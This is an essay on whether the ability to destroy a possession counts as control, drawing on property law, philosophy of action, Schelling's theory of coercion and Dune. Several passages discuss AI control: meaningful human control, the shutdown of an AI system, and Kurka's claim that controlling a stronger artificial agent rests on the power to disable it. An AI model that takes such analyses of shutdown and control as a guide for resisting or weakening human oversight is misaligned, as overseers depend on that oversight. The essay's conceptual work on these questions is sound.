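# Whether Destroying Your Own Possessions Is Control, and What Counts as Control of a System

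## The question and the words it turns on

Control of a thing is, roughly, the power to decide what happens to it. Philosophers, lawyers, engineers and psychologists all work with the word, and they disagree about whether the power to destroy a thing is already control of it or whether control takes something more. One example is enough to test most of the answers. A woman owns a piano, and it burns. The story has five versions:

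1. She burns it on purpose, knowing what it is (the deliberate burning).
2. She drops a match by accident (the dropped match).
3. She burns it in a rage that she cannot stop (the rage).
4. She burns it on purpose, not knowing that her savings are inside (the hidden savings).
5. She burns it on purpose, and burning it is nearly all she could ever have done with it, because she can neither play it nor tune it (the non-player).

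Assume that in the first four versions she plays well and can tune the instrument herself. The piano ends as ash every time.

The dispute has no single founding text, so a reader has to assemble its two sides from authors who mostly were not answering one another. In *The contours of control*, Shepherd (2013) complained that "no general account of control exists". He observed that writers on action usually describe some special kind of control (managerial, attentional, executive) on the way to a topic they care about more. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) similarly found that people writing about artificial intelligence discuss the loss of control at length without first saying what control is. The pseudonymous tsvibt (2022), in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, offered a "word-cloud" instead of a definition, which included "steer", "supervise", "wield"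 and "influence".

### Causing, owning and having control

The woman causes the fire in all five versions, but hardly anyone would say she controls the piano when she drops the match. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, distinguishes causation from control, using remote control and ballistic trajectories as examples. Someone who throws a stone determines its path but can't correct it after letting go, while the pilot of a radio-controlled model aeroplane can keep steering it in flight.

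Someone can cause an outcome by intending it and still not control it. Shepherd borrows a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a man intends to knock over a glass to distract a speaker. The intention upsets him so that his hand shakes and knocks the glass over. His intention caused the result he intended, but the result was still an accident. Philosophers call this deviant causation. The same thing would happen with the piano if a woman resolved to burn it, was so appalled at herself that she fumbled the match, and accidentally set the piano on fire.

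Influence is also weaker than control because a person can influence a matter without settling it. In one of tsvibt's examples, somebody sets the heating to 90 degrees Fahrenheit and then switches on a window air conditioner. The room still gets hot, but the furnace has to work harder. tsvibt treats this as a kind of control, based on force rather than result, but "influence" is the more natural word. It also describes what a neighbour does by repeatedly calling the piano ugly.

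Ownership is a legal relation, and it too comes apart from control. A burglar with a box of matches can burn a piano that belongs to somebody else, while the owner, in hospital two hundred miles away, can do nothing to it at all. (Whether the law gives an owner the right to destroy her property is a separate matter.)

The remaining term is control, and much of the confusion about it comes from conflating having control with exercising it. To *have* control is to be able to bring about what one intends, whether or not one is doing so now. To *exercise* control is to use that ability on a particular occasion. The standard illustration is Harry Frankfurt's, retold in *Agentially Controlled Action*, a paper in the philosophy of action. A driver coasts downhill, content with her speed and direction, and touches neither the brake nor the wheel. Frankfurt held that she is still driving the car because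 she is ready to intervene if something goes wrong.

The paper itself argues that this kind of readiness is not enough for control, and it gives breathing as a counterexample. Most of the time a centre in the brainstem runs a person's breathing, adjusting its depth and rhythm to the gases in the blood, though the person could take over at any moment. If being able to take over were enough, every unnoticed breath would be something the person does. The paper concludes that people control a movement only when they actually intervene in it, often in small ways they do not notice. This dispute is about the movements of one's own body, so it applies to pianos only with some care. But much of the disagreement goes away once having control is distinguished from exercising it. An owner who has not touched her piano for ten years has not been exercising control of it, but she may have had control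 of it the whole time.

Shepherd proposes measuring a person's control by holding an intention fixed, varying the circumstances many times, and counting how often the person succeeds. His darts player, Bill, aims at the bullseye in a hundred circumstances and hits it 11 times, so his degree of control for that intention is 0.11. His control is higher by a looser standard: 46 of the darts land within an inch, and 82 within five inches. The measure also explains why someone can succeed by luck with little control. Frankie, a very poor batter, shuts his eyes, swings and hits a home run. He had the causal power to hit one in those exact conditions, since he did, but he would have missed if the pitch had been one mile an hour faster, so he had almost no control.

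By this measure, almost anybody has a high degree of control over burning a piano, because it will still burn if the weather, the brand of match and the woman's mood change. Far fewer people have that much control over playing a Chopin ballade on it. Control is scored separately for each intention, so the same woman can have nearly complete control for one aim and none for another. In her rage, she would score very high for the intention to burn the piano and close to zero for any intention to stop.

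People also say that someone is *in control* without naming an object, which describes the person more than anything they act on. Chin and colleagues define being in control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They exclude goals that would come about anyway, so nobody is in control of the sunrise, and they exclude luck, so nobody is in control of winning a fair lottery. A woman smashing her piano in a rage may be exercising power over it and still be out of control in this sense.

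### Control of a thing and control of an outcome

Control of a thing means deciding what state it is in, while control of an outcome means deciding whether something one wants comes about. People often have both at once, which is presumably why we use "control" for either, but it is possible to have one without the other. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who brings in a great harvest but cannot cook, so he has done what he wanted with his fields and is still hungry.

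The case of the hidden savings works the same way. The woman puts the piano into exactly the state she chose, so her control of it is as good as in the deliberate burning. But she presumably wanted to be rid of an old piano and otherwise be no worse off. She does not get that outcome, because of a fact about the piano that she did not know.

Philosophers differ over whether control of objects or control of states of affairs is more basic. Kearns, in a research poster at Florida State University, holds that agents primarily control states of affairs, such as *that I am walking along this rope*. Control of an object consists of control of many states of affairs about it, and it varies with how reliably the agent gets results, how finely she can adjust them, and how many of the facts about the object are up to her. A tightrope walker has a high degree of all three over her own body. A person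 who can only burn a piano gets that result reliably, but she can hardly adjust it, and few of the facts about the piano are up to her.

### The two accounts

The *ability account* is the view that being able to alter or destroy a thing is enough to have control of it. The *fuller account* is the view that control also requires at least one further condition, such as intention, understanding, a choice among outcomes, or something of value left afterwards. The fuller account is a family of views that differ on which further conditions are required.

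The clearest source for the ability account is in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Control*, a 1996 encyclopedia entry on Principia Cybernetica Web, Turchin, Heylighen and colleagues write that a controller may change the state of the controlled system "in any way, including the destruction of S [the system]". But they don't define control by this ability alone, because their controller also has a goal and a perception of the system, and compares the two to reduce the difference between them. They also concede that their definition is unusually wide and includes cases that most writers would not call control.

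Kurka (2025), in *On the Prerequisite of Control*, a preprint by an independent researcher, makes a claim that is easily mistaken for the ability account: control is meaningful only if the controller can irreversibly disable or destroy what is controlled. This makes the power to destroy *necessary* for control, whereas the ability account makes it *sufficient*. A person could accept Kurka's claim and still deny that the woman with the matches controls her piano, by holding that control also requires something she lacks.

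Support for the fuller account is more scattered. Hales (2019), in *Moral Luck and Control*, collects definitions of control over events from the literature on luck and responsibility, and several of them supply a condition for that account. Neil Levy requires the agent to know that a state of affairs is sensitive to her actions, and how. John Martin Fischer, writing about the control that moral responsibility requires, describes the agent as selecting among "genuinely open alternatives". *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?*, a training card made in collaboration with Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, divides control into intentions about a thing's state and the ability to bring that state about.

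The two accounts give these results for the piano:

| Version | Ability account | Fuller account |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate burning | She has control | She has control, unless something of value must remain |
| Dropped match | She had control before the accident | She did not exercise control; whether she had it depends on the added condition |
| Rage | She has control | She lacks it if control includes being able to hold back |
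| Hidden savings | She has control of the piano and of the savings | She lacks control of the savings if control takes understanding |
| Non-player | She has control | She lacks it, or has very little, if control takes a choice among outcomes |

The accounts disagree less about the dropped match than one might expect. On the ability account, she had control of the piano because she could have burned it any day she liked. But that account is about *having* control, and it leaves open whether the accident was an exercise of it. Nearly everybody wants to deny that it was, and doing so requires intention or something like it, which is an idea taken from the other account.

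According to Hales, Michael Zimmerman's view is that a person has control with respect to an event if and only if she can bring it about *or* prevent it. The "or" matters for the raging woman, who can bring about the fire but cannot prevent it. She has control if either ability is enough, but not if both are required.

The ability account gives its oddest result in the case of the hidden savings. The woman is about to destroy the banknotes, so she is able to, and the account therefore implies that she has control of money she does not know is there. The training card has a similar everyday case. A user who does not know that a device has an off switch, because nobody labelled it, does not have control of the device, while a colleague who knows about the switch does, even though it works equally well for both of them. A defender of the ability account could reply that the first user has control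 without knowing it, just as someone can have a key in their pocket without knowing it.

### What "meaningful" adds

Much recent writing asks for *meaningful* control rather than just control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Article 36 (2016), the British campaigning organisation that coined it, starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer's indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. The organisation uses "meaningful" to name the threshold that such a person fails to reach. It acknowledges that the word does not specify where the threshold lies, and that "sufficient" or "appropriate" would have left the same question open. The wording is still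 in dispute. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues for "mindful" human control, and reports a proposal by Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute to speak of "meaningful human deliberation" instead.

Anyone who calls for meaningful control is therefore claiming that some control is too limited to matter. The training card's example of such control, which it calls "bare control", is an unmarked dial that lets a person send something left or right but not set how far it goes. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) judges control by responsibility, so control is meaningful when it is effective enough for somebody to answer for the result. Others judge it by safety or by the person's own ends, and these standards can give different answers about the same act. The non-player burned her piano deliberately, so if the smoke ruins a neighbour's curtains, she had enough control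 to owe the neighbour an apology and compensation. But if she wanted music from the piano, that control was never of any use to her. A defender of the ability account can accept all of this and still hold that she has control of the piano, though of a kind not much worth having.

The question comes up for AI because people may be able to stop a system that they cannot direct, and the consequences of stopping it may be more than they can bear. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organization that keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. That organization still has control of its system on the ability account, but it may not on a fuller account based also on what remains after the shutdown.

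## The power to destroy as the mark of ownership and control

The ability account has its longest history in property law, although lawyers mostly ask what an owner *may* do with a thing, while philosophers of action ask what she *can* do with it. Roman jurists, and some later English and American ones, treated the right to destroy a thing as a mark of ownership. In *The Right To Destroy* (Yale Law Journal, 2005), Strahilevitz recounts this history and gives a qualified defense of the right against judges and scholars who want to abolish it.

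### What an owner could lawfully destroy

Under Roman law an owner had the *jus utendi fruendi abutendi*, the right to use a thing, take the income from it, and consume or destroy it completely. People often translate the last of these, the *jus abutendi*, as the right to abuse, and Strahilevitz suspects that this association has given the right to destroy a bad name.

The formula had a practical use, because a person could have extensive rights over a thing without owning it. The *Institutes*, the emperor Justinian's textbook of Roman law, described usufruct as a right to use another person's property and enjoy its fruits "short of waste of its substance", in the translation that appears in Hegel's *Philosophy of Right*. A man with a usufruct over an orchard could eat the apples every autumn, but he could not lay waste to the trees. If two people both had the run of the orchard, asking which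 of them could lawfully ruin it was a decent way to find the owner. Even the owner's right had limits by the later Empire, when a master who murdered his slave was guilty of a crime. (The legal historian Alan Watson thinks the aim was less to protect slaves than to stop a man from wasting an asset that his heirs might otherwise inherit.)

In England the great authority is William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* began to appear in 1765. He called property "that sole and despotic dominion which one man claims and exercises" over external things. Later writers often repeat the phrase, usually without the rest of the sentence. Open Casebook's *Ownership*, a chapter of a property law textbook, reprints it in full. Blackstone begins by remarking that nothing "so generally strikes the imagination" as the right of property, so he was partly describing the hold that ownership has on people's minds.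 He ends with the exclusion of everybody else's rights and does not mention destruction.

His views on destruction come from his discussion of arson. He considered arson worse than theft because a stolen thing only changes hands and can still benefit the public, while a burnt thing is gone. But a man who burnt down his own house committed no felony as long as the fire did not reach anyone else's, though in a town he still risked a fine, prison and the pillory. By the same reasoning, the woman could burn her piano in the middle of her field, but not in the front room of a terraced house.

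Two twentieth-century lists of an owner's rights include destruction. Roscoe Pound's, from 1939, has six entries and ends with the *jus abutendi*. Tony Honoré's, from 1961, has eleven, one of which includes "the liberty to consume, waste or destroy" the thing. Both men chose the word "liberty" with care. In legal theory, a liberty is only the absence of a duty not to do something. A person with a liberty to burn her piano wrongs nobody by burning it, but the liberty doesn't oblige anyone to help her.

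### From the greater power to the lesser

Why would anyone take the most extreme thing an owner may do as the key to all the rest? An opinion by Justice Fenner in the Louisiana case of *Kingsbury v. Whitaker* (1880), which Strahilevitz quotes, contains the clearest argument. Fenner wanted to show that the right to leave property by will follows from ownership itself. An owner who destroys a thing, he observed, can "defeat all possible control of the law" over it. It was then hard to see why an owner who chose to leave the thing in existence should not decide who got it. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

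1. An owner who harms nobody else may destroy what belongs to him.
2. By destroying it, he puts it beyond the reach of the law and of everyone else for good.
3. To leave the thing in existence and name its next owner is to do something less drastic than destroying it.
4. Whoever may do the more drastic thing may do the less drastic one.
5. So an owner may decide who gets his property when he dies.

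Fenner's opinion does not state the general principle in step 4, but the argument needs it. With it, one can derive nearly any right of ownership from the right to destroy. Strahilevitz reports that a few early American courts derived the right to use a thing or dispose of it in much the same way.

The argument is strong as an argument about rights, because someone who has no right to a thing's survival usually has no right to decide its colour either. Suppose the woman wants to paint her piano green and her brother objects. If he admits that he would have had no complaint about her burning the piano, it is hard to see what complaint he can have about the paint.

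The right to destroy a thing does not always include the right to abuse or damage it, however. Strahilevitz criticises Pound for treating abuse and destruction as the same, and gives the example of whipping a donkey mercilessly, which is abuse even though the donkey survives. An owner who is allowed to have the donkey painlessly put down is still not allowed to whip it. Similarly, under the American Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990, an artist can sometimes stop the owner of a painting from mutilating it, but can stop its destruction only if the work has "recognized stature". The owner of a minor painting may therefore be allowed to burn it but not to repaint the face.

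In both cases, the problem is that "less" can be measured in more than one way. Whipping a donkey is less drastic than killing it in that the donkey survives, but worse in that it causes more pain. Mutilating a painting can embarrass its painter in a way that burning it can't. The principle should therefore say that permission to do the more drastic thing extends to the less drastic one only if the less drastic one harms no interest that the other would have spared. With that qualification, Fenner's argument still works for the green piano.

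This reasoning does not work for abilities. If "can" replaces "may" throughout, step 4 becomes the claim that whoever can make a drastic change to a thing can make any smaller change to it. But a man who can smash a clock with a hammer cannot use the hammer to set it, although moving the hands by ten minutes is a much smaller change. Destroying things is easy largely because so many different results count as success. Almost any heavy blow in almost any place will break a clock, while only one of the 720 minutes on a twelve-hour dial is right at any moment.

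The piano owner who cannot play shows the same gap between permission and ability. Apart from limits on noise, she may play whatever she likes, but she doesn't know how, and owning the piano does not give her that ability. Rostill (2024), in *The Pluralities of Property*, examines the legal philosopher James Penner's theory that owning land or goods consists of a right to keep others from interfering with them, together with powers to let people use them and to give them away. The owner may decide what to do with her property free from that interference, including whether to burn it, but the theory does not guarantee her every use she might want. Rostill remarks that it might be in his interest to force Elton John to play his piano, but that this is not the sort of interest Penner has in mind.

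The ability to destroy a thing, even without permission, gives a person a veto over its use, which is the power to stop something without the power to decide what happens instead. A woman who can burn her piano can prevent every future performance on it. She can also keep it from a buyer, or from a sister who has always wanted it. Strahilevitz makes a related point when he describes destruction as an extreme version of the right to exclude, since someone who destroys a vase permanently keeps everyone else from using it. Unlike locking a door, destruction also keeps the owner from using the thing. A veto over every future concert is considerable power, but it cannot bring about a concert. Anyone who concludes from it that she controls the piano's future is considering only what she can prevent.

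### The retreat from the right to destroy

In 1990 *Black's Law Dictionary*, the standard American work, defined an owner as someone who may do as he pleases with a thing, "even to spoil or destroy it, as far as the law permits". Strahilevitz found nearly the same wording in legal dictionaries going back to the mid-nineteenth century. In the 1999 edition the editors replaced the 1990 definition with "One who has the right to possess, use, and convey something". Honoré, who had included the liberty to destroy in his own list, was one of their academic advisers.

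The change in definition is weak evidence that the right to destroy is in decline. The editors rewrote many entries for that edition, and the shorter definition also omits the right to the income from a thing, which landlords still have. Strahilevitz has better evidence from the courts, above all *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust Co.* (1975), which Open Casebook reprints at length.

Louise Woodruff Johnston of St. Louis died in January 1973. Her will told her executor to demolish her house at 4 Kingsbury Place, sell the land and add the proceeds to the rest of her estate. Several neighbours and the trustees of the subdivision sued to prevent the demolition. The house and land together were worth $40,000. The empty lot would sell for $5,000 at most, and demolition would cost $4,350, leaving the estate with no more than $650. The court estimated that adjoining properties would lose about $10,000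 in value and that a comparable house would cost close to $200,000 to build.

The trial court refused an injunction, but the Missouri Court of Appeals reversed, two to one. Judge Rendlen, writing for the majority, found that the demolition would harm the neighbours, the community and the estate and was "without benefit to the dead woman". He called her instruction capricious and held that enforcing it would violate public policy.

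Rendlen stressed that this was "not a living person" seeking to reshape or dispose of her property. His ruling did not bar people from knocking down their own houses. He reasoned that living owners rarely waste what they have, because they want to enjoy it or add to it. An executor with no stake in the house has no such motive for restraint. He quoted an example from the *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of American trust law, in which someone leaves $1,000 to a trustee with orders to throw the money into the sea. If the trustee obeys, he owes the estate $1,000.

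Judge Clemens dissented. Nothing in the record revealed Johnston's motives, so he did not see how his colleagues could know that they were senseless. The beneficiaries, for whom the majority was supposedly saving $39,350, had never objected to the demolition. The city had declared the street a landmark only after Johnston's death, when residents who had learned of the plan applied for the designation. The majority opinion compared the gap the house would leave to a missing front tooth, but the street already had a vacant lot, which the trustees maintained well. Above all, Clemens argued that Johnston had the right to raze the house during her lifetime, and he found nothing to stop her from ordering it razed at her death.

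That last argument resembles Fenner's. Both judges begin with what a living owner may do to her property and conclude that she may decide by will what happens to it. Rendlen in effect answered that the permission depends on a safeguard, the owner's interest in not being ruined, which disappears when she dies. If he was right, Clemens's inference fails even for rights.

Strahilevitz disputes the claim that people lose nothing by having their property destroyed after they die. A living owner can sell a future interest in her house, meaning the right to have it once she is dead. If she instead orders its demolition in her will, she gives up what a buyer would have paid her for that interest, so she bears a cost while she is alive. Because she may not realise this, he proposes that an owner who puts the future interest on the market, learns what it would fetch and turns the money down should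 be entitled to have her property destroyed. The proposal is an ingenious answer to the claim, but it does not protect the neighbours.

Such cases are weaker evidence that the right to destroy is dying out than they appear to be, because most of the litigation is about wills, and judges have reasons to dislike orders from the dead that have nothing to do with demolition. In *Colonial Trust Co. v. Brown* (1926), a Connecticut court struck down a will that barred new buildings of more than three storeys on a valuable site in the middle of Waterbury. That owner wanted to preserve what was there, and the court sided with redevelopment. The *Eyerman* majority nevertheless cited the case with approval. Strahilevitz suggests that both decisions reflect hostility to control by the dead, which seems right. He also found one reported case in which a court ordered a house razed as the will required.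 The city fighting to save that house had tried to demolish it some years before.

Living owners have kept more of the right to destroy, although they have to ask for permission more often. Zale writes in *The Government's Right to Destroy* that tens of thousands of American owners try to demolish buildings every year, for ordinary reasons such as clearing a site or avoiding upkeep. Arson statutes, preservation rules, zoning ordinances and deed restrictions can all get in their way. Strahilevitz cites a Washington case as showing that a city can refuse to let a landlord demolish an old building even after a fire has left it an eyesore and a hazard. Zale adds that the government, by contrast, remains largely free to destroy its own property.

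### Waste, and a baseball

The main objection to the right to destroy is that destruction wastes things that other people could have used. John Locke wrote that "Nothing was made by God for Man to spoil or destroy". American judges also object to waste, but without appealing to God, and as far as Strahilevitz can tell, they have never quoted Locke on it.

Two scholars had recently taken the objection further. Joseph Sax, in *Playing Darts with a Rembrandt* (1999), argued that a collector looks after a great painting for everybody rather than owning it outright. He would take away the right to destroy works of art, literary works, antiquities, letters to and from public officials, and important new buildings, except when artists and writers want to destroy their own work. Edward McCaffery objected to the right to destroy more broadly, calling it "an embarrassment in Anglo-American law". The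 only good reason he found for keeping it was that owners rarely use it on anything durable.

The destruction these writers want to forbid is hard to define. If it includes every failure to make the most of a thing, then a person destroys property by leaving a spare bedroom empty. If it means removing all of a thing's value, then demolishing a castle does not destroy it if somebody can build with the rubble. Strahilevitz uses a definition he admits is imperfect, under which an owner destroys a durable thing when she eliminates the value of every future interest in it that would otherwise be worth something. Burning a piano counts because nobody will pay today for the right to inherit the ashes, but eating a cake does not, because cake is not durable.

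He replies to Sax and McCaffery that owners who destroy valuable things usually benefit from doing so. They may protect their privacy, as when someone burns confidential letters, or make a statement that people would otherwise ignore. He also argues that the right to destroy encourages creative work and candour, presumably because a novelist who knows she can burn her bad drafts will be less afraid to write them. And a general rule against destruction would be enormously expensive to administer.

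One of Strahilevitz's examples is a baseball. During game six of the 2003 National League Championship Series, a spectator, Steve Bartman, deflected a ball in play, and Chicago Cubs supporters came to regard the ball as cursed. A Chicago restaurant chain bought it for $113,824 in order to destroy it, and did so despite protests from the Chicago Historical Society. The case fits Strahilevitz's more general observation that the person who destroys a thing is sometimes the one who values it most, and destroys it to gain attention, reputation or open space.

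This defence helps the ability account less than it might seem to. Destroying something can give an owner privacy, publicity or the freedom to fail. These are reasons to think that destruction can serve a person's purposes, and a believer in the fuller account can accept all of them. The chain paid for control of an outcome, but its control of the ball consisted in being able to smash it, and would have been just as great if the stunt had fallen flat and no newspaper had mentioned it.

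Later writing has mostly agreed with Sax about art and antiquities. In *The legal dimension of Cultural Property ownership* (2011), Meer imagines an eccentric billionaire who tears up a Rembrandt, and recalls that J. P. Morgan was negotiating to buy the whole Chinese imperial collection shortly before he died in 1913. Meer argues that the owner of such things should have no right to destroy them, because they are irreplaceable and money cannot compensate the people who lose them. Meer adapts the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin's idea that some possessions partly constitute a person, and proposes that cultural property does the same for a group.

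The argument is strong for irreplaceable works such as Rembrandts but weak for ordinary possessions such as an upright piano with a cracked soundboard. Strahilevitz's position is also closer to it than it first seems, because he too recommends the Visual Artists Rights Act as a model for protecting irreplaceable works. The remaining dispute is mostly about houses, private papers and occasional items such as baseballs.

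That dispute is about rights, not abilities. A collector who loses the legal right to destroy her Rembrandt can still burn it, so on the ability account she has lost no control of it. This is slightly awkward for anyone who uses the history of the *jus abutendi* to support the account, because the account doesn't distinguish the owner from a burglar who is equally able to burn the painting.

### Destroying a thing as a way of possessing it

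Some philosophers have connected destruction with possession without appealing to the law. Hegel describes using a thing as the satisfaction of a need through the "change, destruction, and consumption of the thing". This includes planting a field as well as eating or burning something, because planting overrides the field's existing character for the sake of a purpose, whereas fencing it only marks it as one's own. On his view, a thing has no purposes of its own, so a person who uses it for hers shows that her will counts and that the thing's independence does not. The woman who burns her piano is an especially clear example.

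That passage does not support the ability account, though it may seem to, because Hegel immediately warns against treating use as the basis of property. Some people excuse the occupation of idle land on the ground that the owner was not using it. Hegel replies that a thing belongs to its owner because of her will, and that use is only one way in which that will appears, so a piano that nobody has touched for ten years still belongs to its owner.

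Other parts of Hegel's discussion favour the pianist. He holds that giving a thing a new form, as a farmer does by tilling the soil, is the most adequate way of taking possession of it. He also says that someone who repeatedly uses a renewable source, and holds back where necessary so that it can renew itself, takes possession of the whole source, not just what she consumes on a given day. He treats training one's body in a skill as a way of taking possession of it too. By that reasoning, a woman who has spent twenty years learning to play, and who keeps her piano out of the damp, possesses her hands and the instrument more fully than anyone could by burning the piano.

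Jean-Paul Sartre went further in "Doing and Having", a chapter of *Being and Nothingness* (1943). He thought that to want to possess a thing is to want it to be part of oneself while it remains a solid, independent object. These two wishes conflict, so the desire can never be fully satisfied. However long the woman owns her piano, it remains something other than her. Destroying it offers a way round the difficulty, because the piano then no longer exists apart from her and survives only as the piano that she burnt. Sartre therefore treated destruction as a form of appropriation. He thought generosity was closely related, because a person who gives a thing away also makes it vanish from her own life by her own decision.

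There is some truth in this. Now that the woman has burnt her piano, nobody can play it, sell it or bequeath it, and she will always be the one who burnt it. But Sartre is explaining what a person may want when she destroys a thing, and he thinks complete possession is unattainable in any case. Someone may burn a piano because she longs to possess it, but that doesn't show that burning it gives her possession, since afterwards she can't even move it across the room.

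### Whether control requires the power to destroy

Kurka maintains that control requires the power to destroy or permanently disable a thing, which may be true even if that power is not enough for control. He concludes that control is inescapably asymmetrical and that any form of safety that relies on it involves "a latent right to kill". He starts with the problem of controlling a more powerful artificial agent, then applies the same logic to human beings and finally to children, presumably to make readers feel how much they had accepted when the subject was only machines.

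Control does not require a *right* to destroy. Someone driving a rented car decides where it goes but has no right to wreck it. A trustee holding a piano for a child may decide where it stands and who plays it but have no right to burn it. These cases are not counterexamples to Kurka's condition, which is about the capacity to destroy. The driver has that capacity, since she could steer the car into a wall.

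The example needs some additions before it bears on Kurka's criterion. Suppose the rental company has fitted the car with brakes that engage before any collision, and with safeguards that stop the driver from ruining the engine. A clerk in the company's office can destroy the car by pressing a key that permanently disables its electronics, but cannot steer it. The driver can no longer destroy the car, but she can still choose its destination, route and speed. On Kurka's criterion, the clerk meets a condition of meaningful control that the driver does not, yet most people would surely say that the driver controls the car. At the very least, she has a kind of control that the clerk lacks, and it consists of more than the ability to end the journey.

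Asymmetry doesn't require the power to destroy either. In the cybernetic definition on Principia Cybernetica Web, the controller acts on the system directly, while the system affects the controller only by changing the controller's picture of it. This difference makes the relation asymmetric, and it would still exist for a driver watching the road in a car that nobody could wreck.

Kurka's step from a capacity to kill to a latent right to kill is even weaker. Fenner's argument fails if one reads a permission as an ability, and Kurka's fails because it treats an ability as a permission. A parent is physically able to do terrible things to a small child but has no right, latent or otherwise, to do them. If Kurka means only that the capacity is always present, even when unused, he may often be correct, but then "right" is the wrong word.

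A more charitable reading would limit the claim to things that can resist. A car does not resist its driver, so the driver needs no last resort. But if an agent has its own plans and more power than the person giving it orders, every other form of control over it might ultimately depend on being able to stop it. This thesis is more plausible, but it makes the power to destroy valuable as the backing for a threat. Lesser threats may then be enough, as detentions are in many schools.

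## Threatening to destroy a thing as control over other people

Near the end of Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), Paul Atreides tells two agents of the Spacing Guild that "The power to destroy a thing is the absolute control over it." This is the strongest version of the ability account, and probably the one most people have met. The LitCharts study guide *Guild Quotes in Dune* gives the line in the same words. A few chapters earlier, Paul makes a slightly milder claim to his mother, that whoever can destroy a thing "has the real control of it".

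The spice is a drug that comes only from the desert planet Arrakis. The Guild runs all travel between the stars, and its navigators are addicted to the spice and need it to see far enough into the future to steer safely. Paul, who leads the planet's desert people, has just beaten the Emperor's army, but a hostile fleet is waiting overhead, and he orders the Guild's agents to send it home. When they talk of an embargo, he threatens to end spice production for ever, makes one of them admit that Paul could do it, and refuses to negotiate. The agents then go to the communications equipment to send the order.

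Paul has the same power over the spice at the end of this conversation as he had at the start. He has gained the Guild's obedience, which he can have only while the spice exists. If he had destroyed the spice before giving his orders, the agents would have had nothing left to protect by obeying him. He can also let the harvest go on, but only because his army holds the planet. His line is therefore badly overstated as a claim about the spice. The scene is a much better illustration of how someone can control people through a thing they depend on.

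### The power to hurt

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), separates brute force from coercion. A person can take what he wants by brute force, or he can coerce someone into handing it over by threatening harm. Brute force succeeds when it is used, but coercion works best when the threat never has to be carried out. "The power to hurt is bargaining power", Schelling writes. One of his examples is the hold that a policeman uses to bring in a prisoner. It hurts unless the prisoner walks, so he walks to jail.

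Suppose the woman tells her neighbour that she will burn her piano unless he pays her. The threat can work only if he cares about the piano and she is able to burn it. He must also believe that she will burn it if he refuses and that she won't if he pays. Schelling insists on this last condition, which people tend to forget, because a victim who expects the harm whatever he does has no reason to comply.

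An owner who threatens to burn her piano has a hold over other people only if they care about it. A neighbour who hates the noise may even help her burn it. Once the piano is burned, she can no longer bargain with it. She may still frighten someone by threatening to burn her next piano, but her hold over that person then depends on the new piano.

Only one of these conditions concerns what she can do to the piano, and it is usually the easiest to meet. In the preface to his book, which Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026) reproduces, Schelling remarks that any delinquent with the price of a box of matches can burn down a house that took years of work to build. The burglar with matches could therefore make the same demand as the owner. If the ability to destroy things were enough for control over the people who value them, that control would be very easy to get,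 but the person making the threat must also be believed, which is the hard part.

### Why the neighbour may not believe her

Suppose the woman values her piano at 100, and the neighbour, who has enjoyed hearing it through the wall for years, values its survival at 500. The woman threatens to destroy the piano unless the neighbour pays her 300.

| What happens | She ends up with | He ends up with |
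|---|---|---|
| He pays and she keeps the piano | 400 | 200 |
| He refuses and she keeps the piano | 100 | 500 |
| He refuses and she burns it | 0 | 0 |

If he were certain that she would burn the piano otherwise, he would pay, since 200 is better than nothing. But once he has refused, burning it costs her 100 and gains her nothing, because the 300 is no longer on offer. If she cares only about the amounts in the table, she will leave it alone. He can work this out too, so he refuses and keeps his 500. Her threat gets her no money, even though nobody doubts that she can burn the piano.

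In practice he may only have a probability *p* that she will burn it. Refusing is then worth 500 × (1 − *p*) to him on average. Paying is worth 200, so he should pay only if *p* is above 60 per cent. If *p* is 10 per cent, he should pay no more than 50.

In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the book, Schelling considers threats that a person would rather not carry out. He advises arranging matters so that one has to act, or would lose heavily by not acting. The woman might leave 150 with a solicitor, who must give it to a cause she detests if Friday comes and the neighbour has not paid but the piano is still standing. If the neighbour refused, sparing the piano would cost her 150 and burning it only 100, so she would burn it. Any deposit above 100 would work, provided the neighbour knows about it and the solicitor won't quietly give it back.

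She could also attach the piano to a device that she cannot switch off and that will set it alight on Friday unless her neighbour pays. This is Schelling's version of burning one's bridges, and it leaves the neighbour with the last chance to prevent the fire. It is also a problem for Paul's slogan, because she gains power over her neighbour by giving up her ability to save the piano, which was part of her control of it.

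A reputation for recklessness can also make a threat credible. Schelling takes an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who supplies anarchists walks freely past the London police with explosives in his jacket and his hand on the detonator. He is safe because the police believe he would use it. Similarly, a woman with a history of smashing things in a rage may get more money from her neighbour by threatening to burn the piano than a calm woman would. But if she is likely to burn it even after he pays, he has little reason to pay.

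Paul's threat is less credible because he also depends on the spice, and one of the agents objects that he would blind himself along with them. He replies that he might do it out of spite or boredom. Shmoop's *Fear Quotes in Dune*, another study guide, attributes his victory to the fear he instils rather than to the spice. That seems right, although Herbert also gives him an advantage that no real extortionist has, because the navigators can foresee what will happen if they disobey.

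### The rabbit

In the spring of 2005 a man using the name James McEahly put pictures of his rabbit, Toby, on a website. He announced that he would have Toby slaughtered on June 30 and eat him unless readers sent $50,000. Sachs describes the case in *Saving Toby*, a comment in the *Yale Law & Policy Review* (2006), and proposes a law against such threats.

By early May, McEahly claimed to have raised more than $28,000, not counting sales of T-shirts and coffee mugs. PayPal then refused on moral grounds to process more payments. Toby apparently survived the deadline, but McEahly made a new demand that people buy 100,000 copies of his book by November 6, 2006. Some people thought the project was a hoax.

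McEahly wrote that he did not want to eat Toby, who was his friend. Admitting that he would lose something by carrying out the threat ought to have weakened it, but a stranger risking a few dollars needs less convincing than a neighbour facing a bill for 300. The donors had paid to save Toby, and within months he was in danger again, at a new price. The piano owner's neighbour should worry about this too, because if he expects another demand next year, he is paying 300 for only one year of music.

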